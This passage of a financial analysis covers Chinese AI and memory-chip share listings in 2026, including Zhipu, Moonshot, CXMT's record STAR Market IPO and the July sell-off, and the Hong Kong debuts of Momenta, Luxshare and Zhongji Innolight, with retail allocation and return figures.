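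Mainland investors held a little under half of the roughly 80 million shares that could trade, a larger proportion than they held of all the shares. They probably had a real influence on the price by the autumn.

But the total includes mainland funds and insurers as well as individuals, so it gives only an upper limit for mainland individuals. It also leaves out individuals in Hong Kong, who buy directly. The placings in July and September went to selected investors, so individuals could have taken part only indirectly, through funds or by buying shares from those investors afterwards.

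Zhipu raised about HK$75.6 billion from its IPO and the two later sales. Individuals contributed HK$870 million of that, just over 1%, through the public offer in January, which is the only stage where the retail share is definite.

### Zhipu's plan for a Shanghai listing

Zhipu originally planned to list on the mainland, switched to Hong Kong in December 2025, and now wants to list in both places. On 17 June 2026, in the same month that Shanghai changed its listing standards, the company completed the supervised preparation that mainland rules require before an application. It plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on the STAR Market, but by early October the Shanghai exchange had not accepted an application.

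The fall in Zhipu's Hong Kong share price has made its planned Shanghai share sale harder to carry out. Zhipu may issue at most 38.77 million shares in Shanghai before over-allotment, so it needs at least 387 yuan (about HK$423) a share to raise the full amount. The Hong Kong price was several times that when Zhipu finished its preparation in June, but on 24 November it was more than a fifth below the required price. At the November price, the maximum number of shares would raise about 11.7 billion yuan.

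Shanghai investors might pay more than Hong Kong ones, as they did for the chip designers. Another difficulty, according to the Eastmoney article, is that regulators will probably ask why a company that has just raised HK$75.6 billion needs more money. A Shanghai listing would at least let mainland individuals enter the lottery for new shares, which is free to enter.

### Moonshot

Moonshot AI makes the Kimi chatbot. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in early 2023. Retail investors could not yet buy its shares in 2026, but its plan to list was a large part of what the press meant by "more listings" to come. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) described Moonshot and DeepSeek as reportedly heading for an IPO.

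Moonshot's preparations for a Hong Kong listing began with its legal structure. The company had a red-chip structure, in which an overseas holding company owns the Chinese business and investors own shares in the holding company. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported that Moonshot told shareholders in May it would dismantle this structure because Beijing was tightening its rules on overseas listings by Chinese companies.

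In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. The company ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. Within days Moonshot sent shareholders a resolution on a Hong Kong listing, which could happen within six months, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The company's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April, and a funding round then under way was expected to value it at more than $30 billion.

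Moonshot confirmed very little of this in public. On 3 August it denied that it would file for a Hong Kong IPO that month, according to Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026). A month later the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially, which allows a company to begin the exchange's review without publishing its accounts. Moonshot declined to comment, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* cited a report by the financial news service IFR that the company aimed to raise about $3 billion and list in the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027.

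By 10 September Moonshot was reportedly considering a second listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, linked this to the company's need for cash and to the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. The fall in Hong Kong's AI shares gave Moonshot another reason to look elsewhere. Zhipu, the closest comparison, sold new shares that month at 76% below its June peak price.

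By October, Moonshot had delayed its planned listing but hoped to raise more money. It had closed its last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and aimed to list in the first quarter of 2027, raising up to $5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report carried in iFeng's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026). Early meetings to gauge investors' interest could start that month, and people familiar with the plan said the timing might still change. As of early December, Moonshot had not listed, and no newer timetable had been reported.

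Moonshot's $50 billion valuation may be difficult to justify. When Bloomberg reported it, Zhipu had a market value of about $39 billion and recurring revenue of perhaps $1 billion. By 24 November, Zhipu's market value had fallen to about $21 billion, assuming the same number of shares. Moonshot's revenue has probably grown a good deal since June, but investors in its IPO will be able to compare its valuation with Zhipu's.

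If Moonshot lists under the same chapter as Zhipu and demand is high enough for the full clawback, individuals would get 20% of the shares on offer. In an offering of $3 billion to $5 billion, that is $600 million to $1 billion, compared with about $110 million for Zhipu. Individuals would also have more alternatives, because most of the shares that investors bought before Zhipu's IPO come out of lock-up around January 2027. That could put up to 180 million more Zhipu shares on the market while Moonshot is trying to sell its own.

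## CXMT: the memory-chip offering and the July fall in technology shares

CXMT was making large profits when it listed in July, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax were each losing several times their revenue when they listed in January. CXMT's revenue in the first three months of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), about 70 times Zhipu's for all of 2025. Its IPO was more than 15 times the size of Zhipu's. Mainland technology shares fell steeply during the same weeks, and some investors blamed CXMT for drawing money out of them.

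### What CXMT makes, and how AI raised its revenue

CXMT makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a processor is working on and lose it when the power goes off. Phones, computers and servers need DRAM. The company started in the eastern Chinese city of Hefei in 2016. By 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with roughly 8% of shipments, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in AsiaOne's *China memory chipmaker CXMT's shares soar in a blockbuster share listing* (2026). Samsung had 36%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron about 24%.

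AI servers need about ten times as much DRAM as traditional ones, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026). As technology companies around the world raced to build data centres, memory ran short and prices rose. CXMT's first-quarter revenue was more than 700% higher than a year earlier.

Most of that increase must have come from prices. CXMT's share of world shipments was about 9% in the first quarter, only slightly above its 2025 share, and world memory output does not grow several-fold in a year.

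AI also affected CXMT mostly indirectly. The memory most closely tied to AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor. US restrictions bar China from importing powerful HBM, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sees CXMT as China's best chance of making its own. But CXMT earned 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from low-power memory, the kind used in phones, and 46% from standard memory for computers and servers, according to National Business Daily.

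AI raised the price of these ordinary chips because HBM takes up so much factory capacity. The Chinese electronics company Sharetronic told investors this in November, according to Shanghai Securities News' *长鑫科技收盘股价，创上市以来新低* (2026). It said that standard memory was still very scarce and that customers had accepted its latest price increase of 30%. CXMT was an AI listing in the sense that it was profiting from a shortage AI had caused.

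Memory-chip shortages eventually end, and the industry has been through many booms and slumps. CXMT itself lost 5.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Gong Chao, a researcher at Tongji University, argued that this boom was different because it rested on demand for AI computing and on China's wish to supply its own chips. Counterpoint estimated that CXMT would need at least 15% of the world market to be competitive in the long term, but forecast that it would have about 11% by 2028. The main obstacle is that trade restrictions led by the United States prevent CXMT from freely buying the best chipmaking machines.

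### The terms of the offering

CXMT offered about 6.69 billion new shares, or 10% of the company, at 8.66 yuan each. That came to 57.9 billion yuan ($8.56 billion), or 66.6 billion yuan with the over-allotment. CXMT's planned projects needed only 29.5 billion yuan.

CXMT's offering was the largest in the STAR Market's history, passing the previous record of 53.2 billion yuan, which the chipmaker SMIC raised in 2020. AsiaOne ranked it as mainland China's second-largest IPO ever, after the Agricultural Bank of China's $22.1 billion sale in Shanghai and Hong Kong in 2010.

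CXMT's allotment filing lists how many shares each group of buyers received and when payment was due. Multiplying each group's shares by the offer price gives the amount it had to pay.

| Buyers | Shares received | Amount paid | Deadline for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 1,667 million | 14.4 billion yuan | 13 July |
| Institutions | 2,173 million | 18.8 billion yuan | 20 July |
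| Individuals | 3,851 million | 33.4 billion yuan | 20 July |
| Total | 7,691 million | 66.6 billion yuan | |

Individuals therefore supplied half the money. In Zhipu's three share sales they had supplied just over 1% that can be traced to them.

The total includes the over-allotment, which became final in late August. The share price stayed above 8.66 yuan for the first 30 days, so the underwriters bought no shares back and CXMT issued 1.003 billion extra shares, according to Cailian Press's *长鑫科技，市值再度站上4万亿元* (2026).

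### Why the retail multiple was so low

On 16 July, 9,428,778 accounts applied for 816.9 billion shares. CXMT's subscription notice gives a retail subscription multiple of 243.93 before clawback. By then the retail tranche already included the strategic investors' leftover shares and the over-allotment. The same applications produce very different multiples depending on which shares count as available:

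| Retail tranche | Shares available | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| As first planned | 669 million | 1,221 |
| With the leftover shares and the over-allotment | 3,349 million | 244 |
| After clawback | 3,851 million | 212 |

Even the 1,221 in the first row is low compared with the previous winter, when individuals applied for more than 4,000 times the Moore Threads and MetaX shares available to them. The ratio is lower because CXMT's offering was much larger. Individuals applied for at least 14 times as many shares in CXMT as in Moore Threads, but at least 240 times as many were available to them before clawback.

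CXMT's larger offering also let wealthy shareholders apply for far more shares. Each applicant could get up to about 1,337 lottery numbers, compared with at most 28 for Moore Threads. Applying for the maximum required owning about 6.7 million yuan of Shanghai stock. Someone who applied for the maximum was almost certain to win some CXMT shares and would win six lots on average. An applicant with the same holdings had about a 1% chance of winning any Moore Threads shares.

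Applicants knew in advance that the odds would be better than usual. Liu's report on the "frenzy" describes a securities account manager encouraging a client to apply for that reason. National Business Daily reported in July that brokers' branch staff had also been promoting the offering on social media, which some analysts thought had raised the number of applicants.

The number of accounts is a better measure of enthusiasm than the multiple, because it doesn't depend on how many shares were on sale. CXMT's 9.43 million was a STAR Market record, beating the 7.13 million for Changjin Photonics in May. The drug developer Trinomab had attracted 5.90 million a few days before CXMT's offering.

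Nearly six million accounts applied for an offering with far less publicity, and CXMT drew about 3.5 million more, an increase of 60%. But most of CXMT's applicants would probably have applied for almost any new share. Applicant numbers had also started rising before CXMT. The three STAR offerings with the most applicants up to that point had all taken place in 2026.

### How technology shares fell in July

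The STAR 50, which tracks 50 large companies on the STAR Market, lost 7% on Friday 17 July and 17% over that week. The CSI 300, which tracks 300 large companies across the mainland exchanges, fell by nearly 4% that Friday.

The CSI 300 lost 9.6% over the month, its biggest monthly fall since January 2016, according to *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The table shows the main events alongside the stages of CXMT's offering.

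| Date | CXMT's offering | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Deadline for strategic investors to pay | MetaX reaches its record high |
| 15 July | | The STAR 50 is down more than 10% in two weeks |
| 16 July | Individuals and institutions apply | |
| 17 July | Lottery draw | The STAR 50 falls 7%, the CSI 300 nearly 4% |
| 20 July | Lottery winners and institutions pay | |
| 27 July | Trading begins | CXMT closes 466% above its offer price |
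| 29 July | | In New York, Micron falls more than 10% and Nvidia 4% |
| 30 July | | South Korea's main share index closes 40% below its record |
| 31 July | | The CSI 300 ends the month down 9.6% |

According to ChinaTechNews.com, Caixin put the STAR 50's fall at 30% from a "mid-July peak". The peak was probably a little earlier, since the index had already lost more than 10% in two weeks by the afternoon of 15 July (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters*).

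If the STAR 50 fell 17% over the week and 7% on Friday alone, it must have fallen about 11% between Monday and Thursday. It could therefore have stayed near its high until Friday 10 July or even Monday 13 July, when MetaX reached its record. The index most likely peaked between the start of July and 13 July.

Technology shares were falling before anyone applied for CXMT shares, although investors already knew that the offering was coming.

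The fall also continued well after CXMT's sale. If the STAR 50 was near its peak at the start of the week of 13 July, it lost 17% by that Friday and then about another 16% by the end of the month.

On 15 July, two days before the 7% drop, the fund managers and analysts Zhang quoted expected the fall to be brief. Chen Ping of HSBC Jintrust, a Shanghai fund company, still liked AI shares because the companies' earnings were strong and spending on AI might grow by about 50% a year until 2030.

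### Did CXMT drain money from other shares?

Before the listing, investors worried that CXMT would draw money away from other Chinese technology companies. *CXMT surges 472% on debut* (Liu, 2026) reports that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded by holding a series of meetings about the market. Zhang's sources also listed the offering among the causes of the July fall in technology shares, along with profit-taking and fear that the US Federal Reserve might tighten monetary policy.

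The dates fit poorly with the simplest version of the argument, that investors had to sell other shares to pay for CXMT. By 17 July, only the strategic investors had been required to pay, and their part came to 14.4 billion yuan. The applications of 16 July tied up no money. They would have tied up 7.1 trillion yuan under the rule in force until 2016, which required mainland applicants to put up the full price before the lottery.

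Institutions are a more plausible source of selling on that Friday. They were due to pay 18.8 billion yuan on the Monday, and some may have sold shares to raise the money. But 18.8 billion is not much more than the 15.5 billion yuan of CXMT shares traded on one day in early November. Selling on this scale could have pushed down a few technology shares but could hardly have taken 4% off the 300 largest companies on the mainland.

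Individuals also had a reason to sell that week. Only their holdings up to 14 July counted towards the CXMT lottery, so anyone who had bought or kept shares just to qualify could sell them from 15 July without losing any lottery numbers. This fits the timing of the steepest falls, but nobody knows how many people did it. They also had some reason to keep the shares, which would count towards later lotteries.

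The argument is stronger when applied to 27 July, the day CXMT began trading. Investors who wanted the shares but had not won an allotment had to wait until then to buy, and could sell other chip shares beforehand to have the money ready. Buyers spent over 140 billion yuan on CXMT that day, more than twice what the company raised. Some of that money plausibly came from sales of other technology shares earlier in the month.

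But the money that buyers spent on 27 July went to other investors, who could put it back into the market. Only the 66.6 billion yuan from the offering went to the company. Index funds also had no need to sell other shares to buy CXMT in July, because the company had not been listed long enough to join the STAR 50 or the CSI 300.

The Chinese government's response provides a rough test of whether the market fell mainly because money went to CXMT. State-owned investors known as the "national team" bought about $9 billion of shares during the sell-off, almost as much as CXMT raised. Companies also announced more share buybacks than at any time since the American tariffs of April 2025. Purchases on this scale should have roughly made up for the money that went to CXMT, but the market kept falling.

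The other causes have more support, though some explain only part of the fall:

- **A global sell-off in AI shares.** Weak results from large technology companies made investors doubt that spending on AI would pay off. South Korea's main index fell 40% from its record, mostly because of Samsung and SK Hynix. Money moving into a Shanghai share sale can't explain a fall of that size in Seoul. On 30 July three Chinese makers of AI hardware, Zhongji Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambricon, lost more than $50 billion of market value between them.
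- **High valuations.** Many AI shares had risen a great deal, so their holders had profits to take. This helps explain why the STAR 50 fell so much further than the CSI 300. It doesn't explain why the fall began in July, since the shares had been expensive for months.
- **Xi Jinping's speech at the AI conference in Shanghai.** Some commentators connected the sell-off with what the Chinese president said there. A speech can move prices for a day or two, but it is a poor explanation for a decline that had begun by 15 July and lasted until the end of the month.

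The evidence for the global explanation is strongest for the last week of July and weaker for the middle of the month, when the STAR 50 had its worst day. CXMT's offering probably made that week worse, mainly because investors sold other shares in anticipation of it, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the month's fall.

Another memory maker, SK Hynix, had raised $26.5 billion on the Nasdaq exchange in New York earlier in July, about three times as much as CXMT. If large offerings do draw money from other chip shares, international investors had SK Hynix's much larger offering to pay for.

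### The first day of trading

CXMT began trading on Monday 27 July at 49.50 yuan, 472% above the offer price. The shares peaked at about 55 yuan, 535% above the offer price, and closed at 49.00, a first-day return of 466%. CXMT was then worth more than 3.2 trillion yuan (about $480 billion), making it the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges. Xinhua reported that it was the first mainland stock with more than 100 billion yuan of trading in one day.

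CXMT's percentage gain was larger than that of Moore Threads, although its offering was more than seven times as big and the market was much worse. Professional forecasters also came closer with CXMT. Before the listing, some brokers had published scenarios valuing it at up to 3 trillion yuan, about a tenth too low, whereas one broker's target for Moore Threads had been less than a third of the first close.

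An investor with one winning lottery number paid 4,330 yuan for 500 shares. At the close they were worth 24,500 yuan, a profit of 20,170 yuan (about $3,000). That was about a twelfth of the profit on a winning number for Moore Threads, because CXMT's shares were much cheaper.

In total, though, CXMT's lottery winners gained far more. By the close, the holders of its 7,702,207 winning numbers had gained about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion), compared with at most about 10 billion yuan for winners in the Moore Threads lottery. The profit averaged about 16,500 yuan for each account that applied for CXMT shares, but few people received that amount, since many won nothing and the largest shareholders won several lots each.

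Lottery winners sold at least 1.9 billion CXMT shares on the first day, about half of what they had received. About 4.5 billion shares were free to trade, of which winners held 3.85 billion and institutions 652 million. Mainland investors may not resell a share on the day they buy it, so each share could change hands only once that day. Trading totaled 140 billion yuan, enough to buy more than 2.5 billion shares even at the day's highest price. Institutions could have sold at most 652 million of those, so the winners must have sold the rest.

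These sellers made a quick profit on shares from a lottery that was free to enter. The people who bought from them took much more risk. Buyers at the opening price were down 1% by the close, and those who bought at the day's high were down 11%.

### The price since July

CXMT's shares kept rising for a while, although the market had just had its worst month in a decade. At midday on 27 August they traded at 59.05 yuan, which valued the company at more than 4 trillion yuan, a level it had passed once before. Investors who bought at the first day's closing price had gained about 20% in a month.

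The share price then fell through the autumn. CXMT's market value had dropped below 3 trillion yuan by late October, and it rose back above that level on 27 October, according to China Securities Journal's *长鑫科技，市值重返3万亿元* (2026). On 3 November the shares fell 7% to 38.80 yuan, their lowest close yet. Much of that drop probably had little to do with CXMT itself, because chip, optical-parts and circuit-board shares all fell that afternoon, and Biren closed below its IPO price in Hong Kong the same day.

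CXMT's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 150.3 billion yuan, above the 110 to 120 billion forecast in its prospectus. But its quarterly profit had nearly stopped growing by the autumn. The profits for the first two quarters below are calculated from the half-year total and the growth rates that Shanghai Securities News reported.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8 billion yuan | about 24.8 billion yuan |
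| Second | 99.5 billion yuan | about 52.9 billion yuan |
| Third | 118.7 billion yuan | 54.4 billion yuan |

Revenue grew 19% between the second and third quarters, but profit grew only 3%. CXMT's managers said on 30 October that they expected revenue to rise again in the fourth quarter and gross margins to stay level. Investors who had bought shares expecting profits to double again may have been disappointed, though there is no direct evidence that this is why they sold. At 38.80 yuan, the shares cost about 19 times the past year's earnings, a far lower multiple than for the loss-making companies that listed in the winter.

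Some of the selling came from large foreign institutions, which were seven of the ten largest holders of tradable shares in CXMT's third-quarter report. Between that report and 2 December, the holding of Goldman Sachs' European bank fell from 96 million shares to 35 million, and that of UBS fell from 59 million to 35 million. These banks often hold shares for clients, so the figures don't show who decided to sell. Some foreign buyers had returned by 2 December, when four of the ten largest holders were foreign, compared with one on 19 November.

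To try to support its share price, CXMT announced on 31 October that it planned to buy back 1 to 2 billion yuan of its own shares. A few days later its chairman proposed raising this to between 2.5 and 5 billion. Even the highest figure is less than 3% of the value of the tradable shares, and less than a tenth of what the company raised in July.

On 4 December the shares stood at 39.30 yuan. The table shows how people who had bought at different times had fared by then.

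| Bought CXMT at | Price (yuan) | Return to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 8.66 | +354% |
| 27 July, opening price | 49.50 | −21% |
| 27 July, intraday high | about 55.03 | −29% |
| 27 July, close | 49.00 | −20% |
| 27 August, midday | 59.05 | −33% |
| 3 November, close | 38.80 | +1% |

A winning lot was still worth 19,650 yuan, a profit of 15,320. As with the winter's chip listings, winners who sold at the first close did better than those who held on, and people who bought from them lost money. CXMT's first-day buyers lost 20%, compared with roughly 50% by late 2026 for first-day buyers of Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, but the CXMT buyers had held their shares for only four months and the others for about a year.

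CXMT was due to join the STAR 50 after the close on 11 December, so funds that track the index would have to own it and sell some of their other holdings to pay for it. In July, such selling of other technology shares had been mostly a fear. At least one index fund had started buying CXMT early. China Asset Management's STAR 50 fund held 59 million shares on 2 December, more than any other owner of tradable shares except the investors who buy through the Hong Kong trading link.

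The second change comes in late January 2027, when the institutions' six-month lock-up ends. They can then sell another 1.52 billion shares, which would increase the number available for trading by about a third.

### Yangtze Memory

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is the other large Chinese memory maker. It makes NAND flash, which stores data in phones and computers and keeps it when the power is off. Xinhua reported that YMTC filed for an IPO in May. In August the Shanghai exchange accepted its application to raise 33 billion yuan on the STAR Market, according to TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC's RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026).

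Acceptance of a listing application is an early step. CXMT still had to get approval from the exchange's listing committee and then register with the CSRC before it could set a price, and YMTC has to do the same.

The 33 billion yuan is also only a rough guide to the final size of YMTC's offering. CXMT needed 29.5 billion yuan for its projects and raised more than twice that. If investors value YMTC as generously, its offering could be large enough to revive the argument that such listings drain money from other shares.

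Individual investors may not see odds like CXMT's again. CXMT's winning rate of 0.47% was well above the previous STAR Market record of 0.30%, which the display maker Everdisplay set in 2021. Much of the difference came from decisions specific to the offering. If CXMT's strategic investors had taken all the shares set aside for them and the underwriters had not used the over-allotment, the same applications would have produced a winning rate of about 0.12%.

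## Momenta, Luxshare and Zhongji Innolight: Hong Kong's July listings

Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, began trading in Hong Kong on 30 July, three days after CXMT's debut in Shanghai. CXMT closed its first day 466% above its offer price, while Innolight closed 2% below its own. Two other technology companies had large Hong Kong listings that month. Momenta, which develops software for driverless cars, closed at its offer price, and the electronics manufacturer Luxshare closed slightly below its own.

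Individuals applied for about 414 times the Momenta shares available to them, compared with 244 times for CXMT before clawback, so weak demand can't be the whole reason.

| | Momenta | Luxshare | Innolight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trading day (2026) | 8 July | 9 July | 30 July |
| Amount raised | HK$5.9 billion ($751 million) | HK$24.3 billion ($3.1 billion) | HK$53.4 billion ($6.8 billion) |
| Retail multiple | about 414 | 3.8 | 16.8 |
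| Cost of the smallest lot | HK$5,912 | HK$6,328 | HK$49,000 |
| Offer price | HK$295.60 | HK$63.28 | HK$980 |
| First close | HK$295.60 (0%) | HK$62.30 (−1.5%) | about HK$960 (−2%) |

Clawback did not affect any of these multiples. Momenta and Innolight each fixed the public offer at 10% of the shares, and Luxshare's multiple was far below 15, the level at which Hong Kong's standard clawback starts.

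Hong Kong newspapers often report only the excess demand, leaving out the shares on offer. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *新股IPO丨中際旭創公開發售超購15.84倍* gives 15.84 times for Innolight, while the company's own figure, reported in Yicai's *中际旭创：香港公开发售获16.84倍认购* (2026), is 16.84 times. This difference of one is trivial for Momenta but matters for Luxshare, whose reported excess was only 2.78 times.

### Momenta

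Momenta started in Suzhou in 2016. It sells driver-assistance software to carmakers such as SAIC, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz, and is also developing robotaxis. Its revenue grew 82% in 2025 to 2.4 billion yuan, but it was still losing money, according to CFi.CN's *Momenta香港上市首日涨1.8% 自动驾驶AI获资金追捧* (2026). Licence fees grew from 20 million yuan in 2023 to 970 million, which probably helps explain why gross margin rose from 17.5% to 71.6% over the same period.

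*China's Momenta IPO oversubscribed 414 times* (Chan, 2026) reports that nearly 210,000 people applied for shares in Momenta, although five other companies were taking applications at the same time. Momenta was the second company that year to get Beijing's permission to list through an offshore holding company, the structure that Moonshot had decided to dismantle.

The public offer contained about 2 million shares, worth HK$589 million. Individuals applied for 414 times that amount, about HK$244 billion, or an average of HK$1.2 million each. Few small investors have that much cash for one offering, so brokers had probably lent much of the money. The shares came in lots of 20, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Launches Hong Kong IPO* (2026), so there were fewer than 100,000 lots, and more than half of the applicants must have received nothing.

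Demand from institutions was also strong, with orders of more than HK$100 billion, about 44 times more than the value of the shares left for them after the cornerstone investors' allocation, according to National Business Daily's *Momenta正式登陆港交所，募资约68亿港元* (2026).

Even so, the shares traded between 13% below and 10% above the offer price in the grey market. On 8 July they opened 1.8% above the offer price, rose further and then fell back to close at HK$295.6, the offer price, Sina's *Momenta港股上市首日冲高回落，收盘持平295.6港元发行价* (2026) reported.

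The most likely explanation is that investors ordered many more shares than they wanted to own. Those who expect to receive a fortieth of their order have good reason to inflate it, and cheap loans let individuals do the same. When trading starts, the price depends on how many people will pay more than the offer price for shares they will actually receive, and evidently not many would for Momenta.

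The offer price valued Momenta at HK$69.6 billion, about 25 times its 2025 revenue. That is expensive, but Moore Threads had listed in Shanghai at 123 times its annual sales, and its shares still rose 425% on the first day.

### Luxshare

Luxshare assembles iPhones and AirPods for Apple. Unlike the loss-making developers of AI models, it is profitable, earning 18.2 billion yuan on revenue of 332 billion in 2025. Its HK$24.3 billion offering was then Hong Kong's largest of the year.

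Luxshare was only loosely an AI listing. It was expanding into connectors, cooling and power equipment for AI data centres, but consumer electronics brought in 79.5% of its 2025 revenue and car electronics another 11.8%, according to The Paper's *"果链巨头"立讯精密港股上市首日破发* (2026). Everything else, including the data-centre business, made up less than 9%. Chen (2026), in *Luxshare's weak HK debut highlights investor skepticism over AI transition*, attributed the shares' poor start to doubts about the company's long-term transformation.

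Reports differ on the size of the fall on 9 July. Chan (2026), in *Hong Kong small-cap IPOs struggle as market chases megadeals like Zhipu AI*, gave a close of HK$57.35, down more than 9% and just above the day's low of HK$57.20. Hong Kong Commercial Daily and The Paper, which published later that evening, gave a close of HK$62.30, so the shares probably recovered most of the loss by the end of the day.

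Anyone who applied for a single lot of Luxshare received it. Jwview's *"港股年内最大IPO"，上市首日破发* (2026) describes one investor, under the alias Yuanyuan, who applied on 1 July after noticing the offering in a trading app and assumed that such a well-known Apple supplier would be popular. After the allotment, Yuanyuan saw that the app had predicted a 100% chance of success and became worried. The lot was down HK$328 by midday on 9 July and HK$98 by the close.

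Yuanyuan had good reason to worry. A small applicant usually gets few or no shares in a popular offering, but gets all the shares they requested when other investors stay away. Someone who applies for every new offering in Hong Kong therefore ends up with more shares in the unpopular ones.

### How a mainland listing anchors the Hong Kong price

Luxshare and Innolight already traded in Shenzhen. A company's mainland and Hong Kong shares carry the same claim on its profits, although investors can't exchange one for the other. Anyone considering the Hong Kong shares could therefore look up what other investors were paying for the same business that day. No such price existed for CXMT, Moore Threads or Momenta before they listed.

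Luxshare's discount is easy to calculate, thanks to a coincidence that Securities Times' *不靠大折扣换认购* (2026) pointed out. The Hong Kong offer price was HK$63.28, and on 7 July the Shenzhen shares closed at 63.28 yuan. At that day's official rate, one Hong Kong dollar was worth 0.86776 yuan:

- Hong Kong offer price in yuan: 63.28 × 0.86776 = 54.91 yuan
- Discount to the Shenzhen price: 1 − 54.91 / 63.28 = 13.2%

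A first-day rise of about 15% in Hong Kong would have closed this gap. A rise like CXMT's would have taken Luxshare to about HK$358, nearly five times the price of the same stake in Shenzhen. Few people would pay that when they could buy the mainland shares instead, as investors in Hong Kong often can through Stock Connect. The mainland price isn't a strict ceiling, but it makes a gain of several hundred per cent very unlikely.

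It also removes the scarcity that helps push up prices after a Shanghai IPO. Investors traded 13.3 billion yuan of Luxshare's Shenzhen shares on 3 July alone, about three and a half times the value of its Hong Kong shares traded on their first day.

The company also has less reason to sell cheaply. Its bankers can point to the mainland price when they negotiate with institutions, and a very low offer price would harm existing shareholders. Some discount to the mainland price is still normal, because buyers want a margin of safety. Securities Times put the discount at about 20% for the appliance maker Midea and 6.5% for the battery maker CATL, and treated Luxshare's 13% as a sign of confidence from global investors. Two days later, Luxshare's shares fell below the offer price. At the day's low, the discount was about 20%, the same as Midea's, which may be closer to what buyers wanted.

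The margin of safety can also shrink before trading begins. Luxshare's Shenzhen shares closed at 66.24 yuan on the day Yuanyuan applied, which made the Hong Kong discount about 17%. By the eve of the listing, the discount had narrowed to 12%, according to CFi.CN's *立讯精密港股上市首日跌9.6%*.

Companies already listed in mainland China made up much of Hong Kong's market for new listings in 2026. In the first half of the year, 24 of them sold new shares in Hong Kong, raising more than HK$120 billion. They accounted for eight of the ten largest IPOs there.

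### Zhongji Innolight

Innolight makes optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back so that servers in a data centre can exchange data through glass fibre. It is the world's largest supplier of them by revenue. Its Hong Kong offering was the city's largest in seven years, as Yap (2026) reported in *Chinese optical parts maker Zhongji Innolight makes lacklustre trading debut*.

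Zhongji Innolight received 62,731 valid applications, fewer than a third of Momenta's, according to Eastmoney's *新股定价丨「光互连解决方案提供商」中际旭创今日上市* (2026). The price may have put people off, since the smallest lot cost HK$49,000 (about $6,250), eight times as much as Momenta's. Someone who applied for one lot had a 70% chance of getting it, and anyone who applied for 16 was guaranteed at least one.

Individuals applied for about HK$90 billion of Innolight shares, a little over a third of the amount they had sought from Momenta. Innolight's retail subscription multiple was about a twenty-fifth of Momenta's, which greatly exaggerates the difference in demand because Innolight's public offer was nine times as large.

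Much of the HK$90 billion was borrowed. Brokers' margin loans for the offering had reached HK$55.99 billion in an early count, according to TechNode's *Zhongji Innolight raises $6.8 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). That is over 60% of the final total, and brokers may have lent more afterwards.

On 30 July the shares fell as much as 5% before closing down 2%. An investor with one lot had lost about HK$1,000, while a winning lot of CXMT had gained 20,170 yuan three days earlier.

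Innolight listed in the worst week of the global sell-off in AI shares, and its Shenzhen shares lost nearly 9% on the day of the Hong Kong debut. A discount in the offer price, like Luxshare's, would explain why the Hong Kong shares fell so much less. The sell-off explains why Innolight fell, but it can't explain why Innolight did so much worse than CXMT, whose shares rose more than fivefold after listing the same week in a market that was also falling.

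Innolight's underwriters had an over-allotment option like CXMT's, and on 26 August they used it to buy all 8.175 million extra shares from the company at HK$980, Yicai reported. The market price had therefore probably recovered to at least HK$980 by then. The extra shares brought the total raised to about HK$61.4 billion ($7.8 billion).

### Who could sell on the first day

Institutions also had a much larger role in Hong Kong. They received 90% of the new shares in Momenta and Innolight, whereas individuals ended up with half of CXMT's.

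The difference was even greater among the shares that could trade on the first day. Lottery winners held about 86% of CXMT's tradable shares, while individuals held only about a fifth of Momenta's tradable new shares. Momenta's cornerstone investors took about half of its offering and had to keep their shares, which left roughly 40% of the offering with other institutions and 10% with individuals. Luxshare's cornerstone investors took a similar proportion of its offering, 48.4%.

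Other institutions in Hong Kong could sell immediately, unlike most of those that bought CXMT shares. The opening price therefore depended mainly on whether professional investors, rather than lottery winners, wanted to keep their new shares.

Hong Kong's exchange also planned to allow short selling of Innolight's shares from the first day. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, so investors who thought the price was too high could bet on a fall even if they owned no shares.

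By July, investors had become more cautious about AI shares, and several companies were competing for their money. Momenta had no existing mainland shares, so those can't explain why its price didn't jump. A Hong Kong listing doesn't prevent a jump by itself either, since MiniMax gained 109% there in January.

### The squeeze on small offerings

Thirteen companies listed in Hong Kong in the week of Momenta's and Luxshare's debuts, and five closed below their offer prices on the first day. Beijing TRT Healthcare lost 39%. The port operator Yongkang cancelled its listing on the evening of 8 July, although individuals using margin loans had applied for more than 6,000 times the shares available.

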